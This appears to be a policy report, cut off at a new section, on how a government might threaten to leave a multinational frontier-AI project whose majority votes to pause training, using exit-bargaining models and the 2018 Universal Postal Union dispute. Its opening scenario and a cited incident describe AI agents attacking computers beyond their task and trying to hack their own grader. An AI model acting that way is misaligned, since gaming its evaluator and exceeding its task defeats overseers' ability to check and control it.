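# Exit threats by member governments when a joint AI project considers a pause

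## What a joint AI project is and how a member could resist a pause

A joint AI project is a program in which several governments together fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time. No such project exists, but Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects studies of how governments might build artificial general intelligence together, perhaps under American leadership. Members of such a project could disagree about when to pause, and a member that lost the argument could threaten to leave.

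Suppose ten governments have set up a joint AI project whose charter lets a majority halt the work. In the third year, the project's evaluators give several hundred copies of a new model a routine software task. The copies attack computers unrelated to the task, and some try to break into the program that grades them. Nobody on the staff can explain why. Nine governments want to stop training larger models for six months while researchers look for the cause. The tenth objects. Its country hosts one of the project's data centers and supplied about a fifth of the project's scientists, and its minister tells the others that the country will withdraw, call its scientists home and continue alone if the pause goes ahead.

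The test result resembles an incident that has already happened, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack its own grader. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines.

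*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal addressed to AI developers, has five steps: evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities; a developer whose model fails pauses certain work; other developers learn of the failure and pause related work; researchers analyze the danger and put precautions in place; and work resumes only when set conditions are met. A failed test triggers the pause in that scheme, but in the ten-government project a vote does, so some governments can be outvoted.

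### Pause, exit and notice

From here on, a pause means a collective decision to stop training or deploying more capable systems for a time. The project continues, its staff keep their jobs, and safety research goes on. A pause goes further than what Amodei calls pacing, which means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. Pacing, he says, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

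Proposals differ widely on how long a pause should last. One of the Forethought notes suggests that the United States pause for a month once AI crosses defined thresholds, and use that time to convene other countries and draft treaties. Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*). Other proposals call for years. The scenario's six months fall in between, and the length matters because of the rules on leaving.

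Exit is formal withdrawal from the project or its treaty. Treaties that allow it commonly set a notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking legal effect. If the project's charter requires twelve months' notice, the tenth government can announce its departure on the day of the vote but is still bound for the whole six-month pause, and resuming training during that time would be a breach. If the charter requires three months, the same government can lawfully resume training for the second half of the pause. A long notice period therefore removes most of the value of lawful exit as a way around a short pause, though a government can still use the year to prepare.

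An exit threat is a statement or signal that a member will leave unless a decision changes. Its credibility depends on the member's outside option, which is what it could get by leaving and therefore the least it will accept for staying. In an invented example, if the tenth government values membership under the pause at 60 and going alone at 50, it would lose by leaving, and the others can refuse to give in if they know the figures. If going alone is worth 70, the threat is serious, and the others must offer at least 10 more to keep the member in. In practice they won't know the figures and will have to guess them from what the member owns, what it has learned inside the project and how its ministers behave.

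### What a member could take home

Much of the outside option depends on three assets. One is the model weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. They are stored as a very large file. A government that copies the file can run the model without repeating the training, and because the project still has its own copy, it may not notice the copying for some time.

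Training compute is the large number of specialized chips, and the power to run them for weeks or months, that developers need to produce new weights. A data center is hard to move across a border, but the government of the member country where it is located controls the police, the grid connection and access to the site. The tenth government in the scenario would take compute home by keeping what is already on its territory.

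Know-how is what the staff have learned, such as which data to use and how to clean it, how to keep a large training run from failing, and which promising ideas turned out to be dead ends. Some of it is in documents, but much of it is only in people's heads. A project can lock up its weights and cut off remote access to its chips, but scientists who return home keep what they learned. So the outside option of a member with many scientists in the project is likely to improve the longer the project runs.

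### Four courses open to the dissenting member

A dissenting member, one that opposes a pause the majority wants, can accept the vote. It puts its objections on the record, stops work along with the other members, and keeps its seat, its access to the models and its say over when training resumes. It may also ask for a side payment, such as money or earlier access to the next system. It can still oppose an extension when the six months run out.

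It can instead stay in and break the rules in part. The government might announce that it will resume training runs below a size it has chosen itself, then some weeks later refuse inspectors entry to its data center, then raise the size of the runs. Breaking commitments in announced, limited and often reversible steps while remaining a member is graduated noncompliance. Its attraction is that no single step looks grave enough for the other nine to expel a member over, and the government can step back at any point if they offer terms. (A government could also cheat in secret, but a secret breach puts no pressure on anyone until somebody discovers it.)

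A member gives up even less by threatening to leave, at least at first. If the other nine drop the pause because they fear the reaction, the tenth government has gained an informal veto, a power to block decisions that the voting rules do not grant, without giving anything up. If the threat fails, a leader who publicly promised to leave and then stays suffers an audience cost, the political damage from not following through. To avoid this, the leader may leave even against the country's own interest. Vaguer signals, such as recalling a few senior scientists "for consultations," carry less of this risk but also put less pressure on the other members.

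The last option is to leave and resume frontier development alone, which this report calls a restarted national program. It is the hardest option to reverse. The departing government loses the shared models, its partners' chips, and any influence over what the others do next. The remaining nine must then decide whether to keep pausing while a former partner trains, which may be the outcome they paused to avoid.

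A government can try these options in sequence. It might first threaten to leave, then test the other members with a small breach, and leave only if neither works. At each stage, the majority sees behavior consistent with both preparing to leave and bargaining for a better deal.

### Why members might disagree in good faith

It would be a mistake to treat every objector as reckless or as a blackmailer. A rough calculation shows how honest governments can part ways. Let *p* be the chance that carrying on at full speed leads to disaster, *r* the share of that chance that six months of research would remove, *L* the loss if disaster comes, and *D* what the delay costs a given member. That member gains from the pause if

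*p* × *r* × *L* > *D*.

In an invented example where *L* is 1,000, *p* is 5 percent and *r* is one fifth, the pause is worth 10. A government that loses 4 from the delay should vote for the pause, and one that loses 15 should vote against it, even though they agree on every fact about the model. A government that also loses 4, but believes six months of research would remove a twentieth of the danger rather than a fifth, values the pause at 2.5 and votes against it.

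Each of these quantities is open to dispute. A frightening test may reveal a flaw in one model or a tendency in all of them. The OpenAI incident raised the same doubt. Amodei wrote that it would be easy but mistaken to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, because similar if less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His view of the value of extra time has changed as the models have changed. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the systems were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concludes from the same models that many years are necessary. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible,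 partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation over an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, a six-month pause removes little of the danger by itself, and governments might disagree about whether that is a reason to pause for longer or not to pause at all.

Delay would affect members just as unevenly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which favors halting dangerous AI advances by treaty, concedes that its plan would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through verification and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A country with no leading AI company and no chip industry would avoid most of these losses. Differences in security add to this unevenness. A commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework Transfers,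 the Leverage Doesn’t*, traces the AI race to states that fear dependency, armed forces that fear surprise and governments that fear strategic inferiority, and asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not verify Beijing's compliance. A member with a hostile neighbor outside the project could sincerely raise the same question with its partners, but a member that only wanted a larger side payment would raise it too.

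### The debate over slowing AI in late 2026

Nobody has yet had to hold such a vote, but within a few months the question of whether to slow down has become central to AI politics. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, but said that the means were missing and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories came from firms that normally compete fiercely. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Another signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate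 catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Company leaders went further in September, when Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that development needs to slow. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. It also gave Amodei's ranking of possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei defended the speed limit by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives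 up little strategic advantage. That argument does not apply to a full pause, which gives up more.

Governments made their own appeal on September 21, when the office of the Finnish president posted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by the next day it had the support of leaders and ministers from 21 countries and of the European Commission. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. They included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. In November, governments agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands,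 2026) that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. This is an argument for cooperation, but it falls well short of a shared program with the power to stop work.

Analysts at Fudan University read a report that Anthropic issued in mid-2026 as a public call for a global pause. At the end of November, however, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. On December 6, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the United States should pause alone, but that both should join a truly global, verifiable pause that included China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he expected such a pause to give safety researchers at least another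 year or two. He rated the chances of achieving one as very low, particularly the chances of "keeping it in place for an extended period ..." as quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

Amodei runs a company that would lose business in a pause, and he was talking about rival powers with separate programs. Partners in a joint AI project would have more reason to keep to a pause, since a member that left would lose its access to shared models and its say in decisions. But the project would also have taught that member much of what it needed to go on alone. Amodei's doubt is less about getting governments to stop than about keeping them stopped. The nine governments in the scenario face that problem before they vote, and fear of defection might stop a majority from pausing.

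## How the risk of exit changes a majority's decision to pause

Whether nine governments should let one objector stop them from pausing is partly a matter of arithmetic, which starts from a distinction the economist Albert Hirschman drew in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, people can leave, as customers do when they switch brands, or they can stay and press for improvement. Hirschman called the first response exit and the second voice. He argued that easy exit can weaken voice. For example, when the parents who care most move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their sharpest critics. He used "loyalty" to mean whatever keeps such people inside and complaining.

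The possibility of exit can also make a member's objections more effective, because leaders have a reason to listen to a member who might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a game. Leaving hurts the member, and the leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy the member will accept. Speaking up has drawbacks too, but it gets the member a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. In a joint AI project, those gains would include the pooled chips and staff, and the safety of not having a former partner training AI alone. A dissenting member could try to get concessions in return for that safety.

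### What a majority can impose

The working paper *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, argues that a right to leave works as insurance, which is why a government would join an organization in which others can outvote it. The paper divides members into a core bloc, which has enough votes to pass what it likes, and a weak bloc, which does not. Weakness here means a shortage of votes, so a rich and well-armed state can be weak if its preferences are unusual. In a joint AI project, the outvoted member might own most of the chips.

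Let θ be the weak bloc's gain from membership, relative to a payoff of zero outside the organization. The core proposes a policy that lowers the weak bloc's payoff by *x* and raises its own by the same amount, and the weak bloc then decides whether to stay. If leaving carries no penalty, the weak bloc gets θ − *x* by staying and zero by leaving, so it stays as long as *x* is no greater than θ. The core can work this out in advance, so it sets *x* equal to θ, and the weak bloc stays without any need for a threat. Threatening to leave would not win the weak bloc a better deal, because the core knows that it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

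So an exit right protects the weak bloc much less than a veto does. With a veto the bloc keeps the whole of θ, while free exit assures it only that membership will not leave it worse off than before. But an exit right can protect the bloc without being used. Daßler and colleagues warn against concluding that an unused exit clause has no effect, and the same caution applies to pauses. If the nine governments privately judge that the tenth will not accept a year-long pause, they may never propose one, and a historian reading the minutes would find no threat to leave and no sign that the nine had backed down.

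In the model, every unit the weak bloc loses goes to the core, so the core always pushes the bloc to the limit of what it will tolerate. This fits a pause badly, because a majority that pauses for safety gains nothing from pausing longer than the research needs. The limit matters to the majority only when the research needs more time than the dissenting member will tolerate.

The three researchers tested their idea on 264 organizations founded between 1945 and 2014. If exit rights are insurance against being outvoted, founders should write them into charters more often where members have no veto, and they did. An exit clause appeared in 39 of the 94 organizations that decide unanimously (41 percent), in 70 of the 122 that decide by majority (57 percent) and in 37 of the 48 with weighted voting (77 percent), where powerful states usually cast more votes. In a regression that controlled for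 differences in members' power and preferences, the organization's size, its subject and the period, the predicted chance of a clause was about 40 percent under unanimity and almost 70 percent without it. At least some officials saw the connection at the time. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by the same three researchers, quotes an adviser to the US State Department who wrote, about the founding of the International Monetary Fund, that small nations' freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger voters.

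*Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans 2024) reports that vetoes and exit rights substitute for each other in organizations created by 2005. The study is decent evidence about how governments write charters but rather thin evidence about pauses, mainly because its data record whether a clause exists, not whether a member ever used one to change a decision. Founders choose the voting rule and the exit rule together, so Daßler and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other, and only 171 organizations had data on every control variable. The coding also leaves out important terms. For example, a state can leave the International Criminal Court on a year's notice, but leaving does not free it from cases already under way.

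### How long a pause a member will bear

Leaving a joint AI project would not be free. Besides losing θ, the member would face legal disputes, a damaged reputation and perhaps retaliation. Call these costs *c*. Leaving is then worth −*c* instead of zero, and the member stays as long as

*x* ≤ θ + *c*.

Suppose the tenth government values membership at 6, would lose another 3 by leaving, and loses 1 for each month of pause. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative.) It will stay through a pause of up to nine months. The six-month pause in the scenario is well under that limit, so its minister's threat to leave is a bluff, but a twelve-month pause would make it leave. A side payment worth 2 would raise the limit to eleven months.

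That calculation leaves out what a member gains by leaving if the others keep their promises. Daßler and colleagues include this gain, γ, which lowers the limit to θ + *c* − γ. For an AI pause it could be the largest term, since a government that trains while nine partners pause catches up, or extends its lead, every month. Suppose the gain is worth half a unit a month. A pause of *m* months then has a cost of *m* for a member that stays and a gain of *m*/2 for one that leaves, so the member stays only while *m* + *m*/2 ≤ 9. The longest pause it will accept falls from nine months to six. If the others would resume training on the day it left, there would be no such gain and the limit would return to nine months.

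A member's leverage also depends on how much its exit would hurt the others. *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (Slapin 2007) models bargaining between a state that wants closer integration and a laggard that does not. If leaving would hurt the laggard badly and its partner hardly at all, the possibility of exit works against the laggard, because the partner can tell it to accept the terms or go. Slapin's examples are British. In 1974 Harold Wilson threatened to take the country out of the European Community and, after months of talks, announced that he had won significant concessions. When Britain resisted plans for a European monetary system in 1978, France and Germany threatened to exclude it. In the 1980s they used the same threat to get Margaret Thatcher to accept majority voting on the internal market.

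The nine governments could not dismiss the tenth so easily. Britain could stay out of a monetary system without endangering its members, but a government that restarts frontier training might endanger everyone, including the governments that told it to leave.

### When a majority should risk an exit

Let *p*0 be the chance of catastrophe if the project carries on and *p*1 the chance if it pauses. The dissenting member responds to the pause by leaving with probability *q*, and its restarted national program adds *d* to the chance of catastrophe. If the other members keep pausing after it goes, the danger under the pause is *p*1 + *q* × *d*. Pausing is the safer choice when this is less than *p*0, which means when

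*q* < (*p*0 − *p*1) / *d*.

The right-hand side is the break-even exit probability. If a pause cuts the danger from 10 percent to 2 percent and a leaver adds 20 percentage points to it, the majority should pause if it thinks the chance of exit is below 40 percent. If a leaver adds only 5 points, the majority should pause even if exit is certain, because the total danger would be 7 percent, which is less than 10.

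The majority might not keep pausing, though. Suppose that a departure makes the remaining members resume as well. The danger is then *p*1 if the member stays and *p*0 + *d* if it leaves. Weighting these by their probabilities and comparing the result with *p*0 gives a stricter limit:

*q* < (*p*0 − *p*1) / (*p*0 − *p*1 + *d*).

With the same figures, the limit falls to about 29 percent for the dangerous leaver and about 62 percent for the milder one. The table also includes a weaker pause that reduces the danger by one percentage point, as the six months of research did in the earlier example.

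| Danger the pause removes | Danger a leaver adds | Break-even exit probability if the others keep pausing | Break-even exit probability if the others resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 20 points | 40% | 29% |
| 8 points | 5 points | None: pausing is safer even if exit is certain | 62% |
| 1 point | 20 points | 5% | 5% |
| 1 point | 5 points | 20% | 17% |

A majority can accept a fairly serious risk of exit for a pause that would do a lot of good, but hardly any risk for one that would do little. Offering the objector a shorter pause, the obvious compromise, makes exit less likely but also reduces the benefit that justified taking the risk. The inequalities include only the chances of catastrophe, so a government that also considers the losses from delay will want the risk of exit to be somewhat below the limit.

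The share of past exit threats that governments carried out gives a first guess at *q*, and *d* depends on what chips, weights and staff the departing government could assemble. Which of the two right-hand columns applies depends on whether the remaining governments would find it worthwhile to hold back while a former partner races.

### Holding back against a racer

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that whether rival developers would hold back from racing depends on how great the danger is. In its model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. The risk of disaster rises with how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and a disaster ends the profits of both. The speed of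 safety as a fraction of the maximum speed is *g*. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does.

If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm does better by racing. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and restraint are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, the hazard is 0.9, and the leader faces a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then races, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once.

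Pausing can still reduce risk after a government leaves the project, because the risk depends on whoever has the most advanced AI. A government that starts behind the project adds little danger until it approaches the project's level. Once it overtakes the project, the remaining members' pause no longer limits how advanced the leading AI is. The remaining members might therefore do best to keep pausing after a departure and review the decision as the departing government catches up.

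*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar choice between two states, each of which can pause or race toward superintelligence. A racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it built. In one region of the model, labeled "Subversion," the leading state pauses and the laggard races. One example is a winner-takes-all contest with moderate uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.2 in the paper) and a leader that has a 75 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The paper's formulas imply that this leader pauses against a racing laggard once a catastrophe is at least 0.58 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches 1.64. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, even though both consider a catastrophe equally bad.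 A small member that leaves a large project would be in the laggard's position.

The nine governments might gain by promising to resume if the tenth leaves, even if they would rather keep pausing. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sustain a slow pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up, provided that each always prefers joint restraint to a joint race. In the earlier example, a believable promise to resume lengthens the pause that the tenth government will accept from six months to nine. But if that government leaves anyway, the others must do what they paused to avoid. Suppose that *d* is 20 points and *q* is 35 percent when the others intend to keep pausing. The danger under the pause is then 9 percent. If the promise to resume cuts *q* to 20 percent, the danger falls to 7.6 percent. If it cuts *q* only to 30 percent, the danger rises to 10.4 percent, which is worse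 than not pausing.

The threat of a race is also hardest to believe when the hazard is greatest. In Fudenberg and Koh's proof, the threat is credible because the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. Above that cutoff, carrying out the threat would hurt those who made it.

### What leaving is worth to the member

The dissenting member has its own calculation to make, and it may be worse placed than its minister suggests. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant chip components that could verify or enforce AI agreements, ask when a power would gain by breaking such an agreement. Breaking it is unattractive if

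value of winning × chance of survival × chance of winning < value of cooperation.

They set the value of cooperation at 1 and count both defeat and catastrophe as zero. In their example winning the race is worth 1.5 and a race ends in catastrophe with a probability of 10 percent. The product of 1.5 and 0.9 is 1.35, so breaking the agreement pays only for a government that puts its chance of winning above 1/1.35, or 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, a chance of 56 percent is enough, though a one-in-three risk of catastrophe would push the figure back to about 75 percent. And if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 minus 1 divided by the value of winning (a third, in the original example), even certain victory does not justify the race. (The paper prints this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, which does not follow from its own condition.)

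Aarne and Petrie's condition describes two powers and a secret violation, so it needs adjusting for a member that leaves a joint project. A pause makes staying worth less to a member that objects to it. If the pause cuts the value of cooperation from 1 to 0.8, the chance of winning needed to make leaving worthwhile drops from 74 to 59 percent. Aarne and Petrie also assume that the other side races as soon as it detects the violation. If the other nine governments raced with most of the chips and scientists, a member with one data center would struggle to reach 59 percent. If the nine keep pausing, its chances improve greatly, and it may also expect to develop AI more safely because it has no one to outrun.

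A government that leaves the project over a pause might still end up worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates its case with a table in which mutual restraint is worth 5 to each side, while racing against a side that holds back is worth 3 to the racer and 0 to the other. Racing unopposed is therefore worth less to a government than mutual restraint. A government that accepted these payoffs would never leave over a moderately burdensome pause, whatever the others did. A government that believed it could build the technology safely by itself would reject them, and a minister who threatens to leave probably needs to convey that belief above all.

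Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather lose to other humans than perish at the hands of AI, so valuing both outcomes at zero makes racing look somewhat less tempting than it is. But a member that announces its exit gives up surprise. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, the sides keep to a slow pace only if each can see the other's progress soon enough, because a hidden racer builds a lead before anyone responds. The worrying case is therefore a member that trains in secret before giving notice.

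### Hidden payoffs, several dissenters and disputed risks

With known payoffs, exit should hardly ever happen, because the majority would stop just short of provoking it. Suppose instead that the nine other governments know that membership is worth 6 to the tenth, but think it equally likely to lose a further 1 or 5 by leaving. If it gains nothing from the others' restraint, the longest pause it will accept is either seven or eleven months. A seven-month pause is safe, while a nine-month pause carries a 50 percent chance of exit. Suppose also that a nine-month pause would cut the danger from 10 to 2 percent if everyone stayed, but an exit would add 20 percentage points. The nine-month pause then reduces the expected danger only if the chance of exit is below 40 percent, so the majority should choose the shorter pause or none. The tenth government has then won a concession without anyone knowing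 whether it would have left.

The majority can't establish whether a member would really leave by asking it. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, shows that when states negotiate deep cooperation, those with strong outside options have a reason to claim that their options are weak, either to collect compensation or to avoid paying it. A member that threatens to leave has the opposite motive and will exaggerate how strong its options are. Neither claim is good evidence. Expensive preparation, such as building a national data center before the vote, is better evidence, but it also makes leaving easier, so the member's outside option may improve while the majority waits for proof.

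Cooperation can itself make it easier for a member to leave. Urpelainen recounts that in talks on a joint European fighter aircraft between 1983 and 1985, the French feared that West Germany would "take the technology and run," and the two countries failed to agree. Outside observers can misjudge whether a threat to leave is credible as badly as negotiators can. Slapin wrote in 2007 that no current member could credibly threaten to leave the European Union, but British voters chose to leave in 2016.

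A pause that would reduce expected risk with one potential leaver can increase it with two. For each member that might leave, the majority has to multiply the probability of exit (*q*) by the danger that exit would add (*d*), then sum the results. Two members that each have a 25 percent chance of leaving, and would each add 20 points of danger, add 5 points apiece to the expected risk. If the pause removes 8 points, it still lowers the total risk with one such member but raises it with both. This sum treats the departures as independent, but one exit could encourage another, as nationalist parties elsewhere hoped after the Brexit referendum. Two leavers could also pool their chips and scientists in a single program more dangerous than two small ones. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, but they expect that more players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is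 rational.

The members of the majority would also have to agree about the risks, but experts disagree about them. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 percent figure from surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent. Respondents in an earlier survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Suppose that a pause removes four fifths of the danger and that a government that leaves adds 20 percentage points. A government that starts from 5 percent would then break even on pausing if the chance of exit were 20 percent, while one that starts from 31 percent should pause even if exit is certain.

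This disagreement may do less harm than it seems to. If the more worried government also thinks a leaver's program is proportionally more dangerous, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor and the limit does not change. So governments that disagree widely about AI in general can still agree on whether to risk an exit. They need to settle how dangerous a lone national program would be compared with the project, and a member that trusts its own engineers more than the project's will judge this differently from its partners.

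Finally, the break-even calculation assumes that nobody leaves if the majority gives in, but members can leave for other reasons. In the model of Daßler and colleagues, a bloc that is free to exit leaves even without an unwelcome policy if it gains more from the others' continued restraint than from membership. A joint AI project could reach that point once a member has learned most of what its partners can teach. The relevant figure is therefore how much the pause increases the chance of exit. If the tenth government would leave with a probability of 15 percent in any case, and would be just as dangerous either way, the majority can accept a total exit probability of 55 percent instead of 40. Refusing to pause could also drive members out. A government convinced that the next training run might end in disaster has little reason to keep paying for it. Its departure would probably not create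 a rival program, but the project would lose a vote for caution.

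## The 2018 threat to leave the Universal Postal Union, and how often such threats are carried out

A majority considering a pause needs to estimate how likely a dissenting member is to leave, and past exit threats are a natural source of evidence. One threat from 2018, made in a dispute over postage on small packages, is unusually well documented. The Universal Postal Union, a United Nations agency that dates from 1874, sets the terms on which its 192 member countries deliver one another's mail. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave. It withdrew the notice with a week left because the other members had changed the rules.

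### The quarrel over delivery rates

When someone in Shenzhen mails a phone case to Chicago, the US Postal Service delivers it, and the Chinese post office pays for the delivery at a rate the union sets. These payments, called terminal dues, were lower for poorer countries, and China still paid the lower rates. *International Mail* (GAO, 2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the Postal Service's losses on inbound international mail at $66 million in fiscal year 2012 and $135 million in 2016, mostly from small packages sent from China. Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, gave a figure of $300 million to $500 million a year. *Higher U.S.-International Postal Rates Loom Before Christmas* (Keaten, 2019) quotes his complaint that manufacturers in Cambodia and China paid less to send a small parcel to New York than American manufacturers paid to send it from Los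 Angeles.

The arrangement gave American consumers cheap deliveries and helped some American businesses, but it hurt express carriers and firms that competed with Chinese sellers. GAO's *International Mail* (2017) concluded that nobody had the data to measure these effects.

The union already planned to revise its rates, but slowly. According to the Universal Postal Union's *FAQ* (2019), members were to decide on a new system at their regular congress in August 2020, and it was to take effect in January 2022. In August 2018 Trump set out his demands in a memorandum. The next month, a special congress in Addis Ababa agreed only on a plan to prepare for the 2020 decision. On October 17 the union received a letter from the United States saying that it would withdraw in one year.

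When the White House announced the notice, it said that American diplomats would use the year to negotiate and that, if the talks succeeded, the government was "prepared to rescind the notice of withdrawal and remain in the UPU." It also said that the United States would begin setting its own delivery rates by January 1, 2020.

### Defeat and compromise in Geneva

The union's governing council responded within the month by speeding up its work on rates. By April 2019 it had three proposals. Option A brought forward the increases that members had already scheduled. Option B let countries set their own rates from 2020, with ceilings tied to domestic postage. Option C phased in self-set rates between 2021 and 2025. In June the members voted by mail to hold a special congress, only the third in the union's history, and it opened in Geneva on September 24.

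The United States wanted Option B, but members rejected it in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with nine abstentions, according to CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019). The UPU decides such questions by simple majority, so the vote could have settled the matter. But the American withdrawal was 23 days away. The United States, China and a group of European countries worked out a compromise, which then went through consultations with about 30 countries, according to NALC, the American letter carriers' union. The congress adopted it by acclamation the day after the vote.

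The compromise allowed any country that received more than 75,000 metric tons of mail a year to set its own rates from July 1, 2020. Only the United States received that much. CEP-Research's *USA claims “total victory” in UPU compromise deal* reports that the new rates could not exceed 70 percent of domestic postage at first, with the ceiling rising gradually to 80 percent, and that a country that took up the offer had to pay the union $40 million over five years. Other countries would move to self-set rates more slowly, between 2021 and 2025. In a letter dated October 10, which Parcel and Postal Technology International (2019) quotes, the United States confirmed that it would remain a member.

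The United States lost a vote and a day later obtained most of what it had wanted. Its threat induced a majority to change rules that it had just declined to change, whereas an informal veto only stops a majority from acting. The United States made concessions too, accepting ceilings, a $40 million payment and a date six months later than its own deadline. Navarro denied that the payment had bought the deal.

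The members could settle because they could exempt one country and keep the rest of the system intact. Governments in a joint AI project would find that harder. An exemption that let the tenth government continue training large models would defeat the purpose of the pause, although the other nine could allow it smaller runs that their evaluators considered safe. The United States also had considerable support in Geneva. Fifty-seven countries voted for its preferred option, and the union's head, Bishar Hussein, said after the deal that "many other disappointed countries" might have left as well, according to the Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates* (2019). In the ten-government scenario, no other government votes with the objector.

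The US Chamber of Commerce thought the threat had brought about the reform. Shortly before the congress, its policy chief wrote to Navarro that the debate "would never have materialized" if the administration had not been willing to consider withdrawal. The Chamber wanted the reform and had reason to flatter the man negotiating it, but the dates support its view. The United States began setting its own rates 18 months before any change would have taken effect on the union's original schedule.

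Winning higher rates also had drawbacks for the United States. GAO found that the Postal Service's international mail fell from about 1 billion pieces in 2017 to about 355 million in 2022. Postal officials attributed the drop mainly to the higher rates, though the pandemic and new customs laws also played a part. American businesses also had to pay more to mail goods abroad.

### Why the other members believed it

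A formal notice of withdrawal, unlike a speech threatening one, makes leaving the default. After the United States gave notice in October 2018, it had to make a new decision to stay in the union. If talks had dragged on or officials in Washington had lost interest, its membership would have ended on October 17, 2019.

A notice alone, though, commits a government to very little until the date is close, because the government can cancel it at any time. The preparations that followed were better evidence that the threat was serious. Supply Chain Dive (2019), a trade publication, obtained an August 22, 2019 email in which the Postal Service told a business customer that its discounted international rates would end on October 1 unless the customer heard otherwise. Other customers received similar messages. Glenn Gooding, who headed a shipping consultancy with such a contract, thought private carriers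 might charge double or triple the old rates. The online postage company Stamps.com had a service ready that did not depend on American membership. If the government had been certain it would stay, it could have spared businesses this disruption just before Christmas.

The United States could also have managed outside the union. It could make separate deals with other countries' post offices, which Gooding's colleague Matthew White expected to be fairly easy with European allies and much harder with China. Other countries needed access to its market. The Daily Signal's *A US Victory at the Universal Postal Union*, an admiring account in a conservative outlet, attributes the American success partly to the fact that the country handles about half of the world's mail. Washington had also announced that it would set its own rates whether or not it left. If the other members had refused its demands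 and it had stayed, they might have had a member that openly broke the rules, which was hardly better than losing it.

Finally, the other members could expect the threat to end if they met the demand. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a threat works only when the target believes both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not. The United States wanted a pricing rule changed, and once the union changed it, there was little left to demand. But a member that blocks one AI pause by threatening to leave can make the same threat after the next alarming test result. The majority should therefore discount that member's promise to stay, which would last only until the next vote.

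### How often members leave

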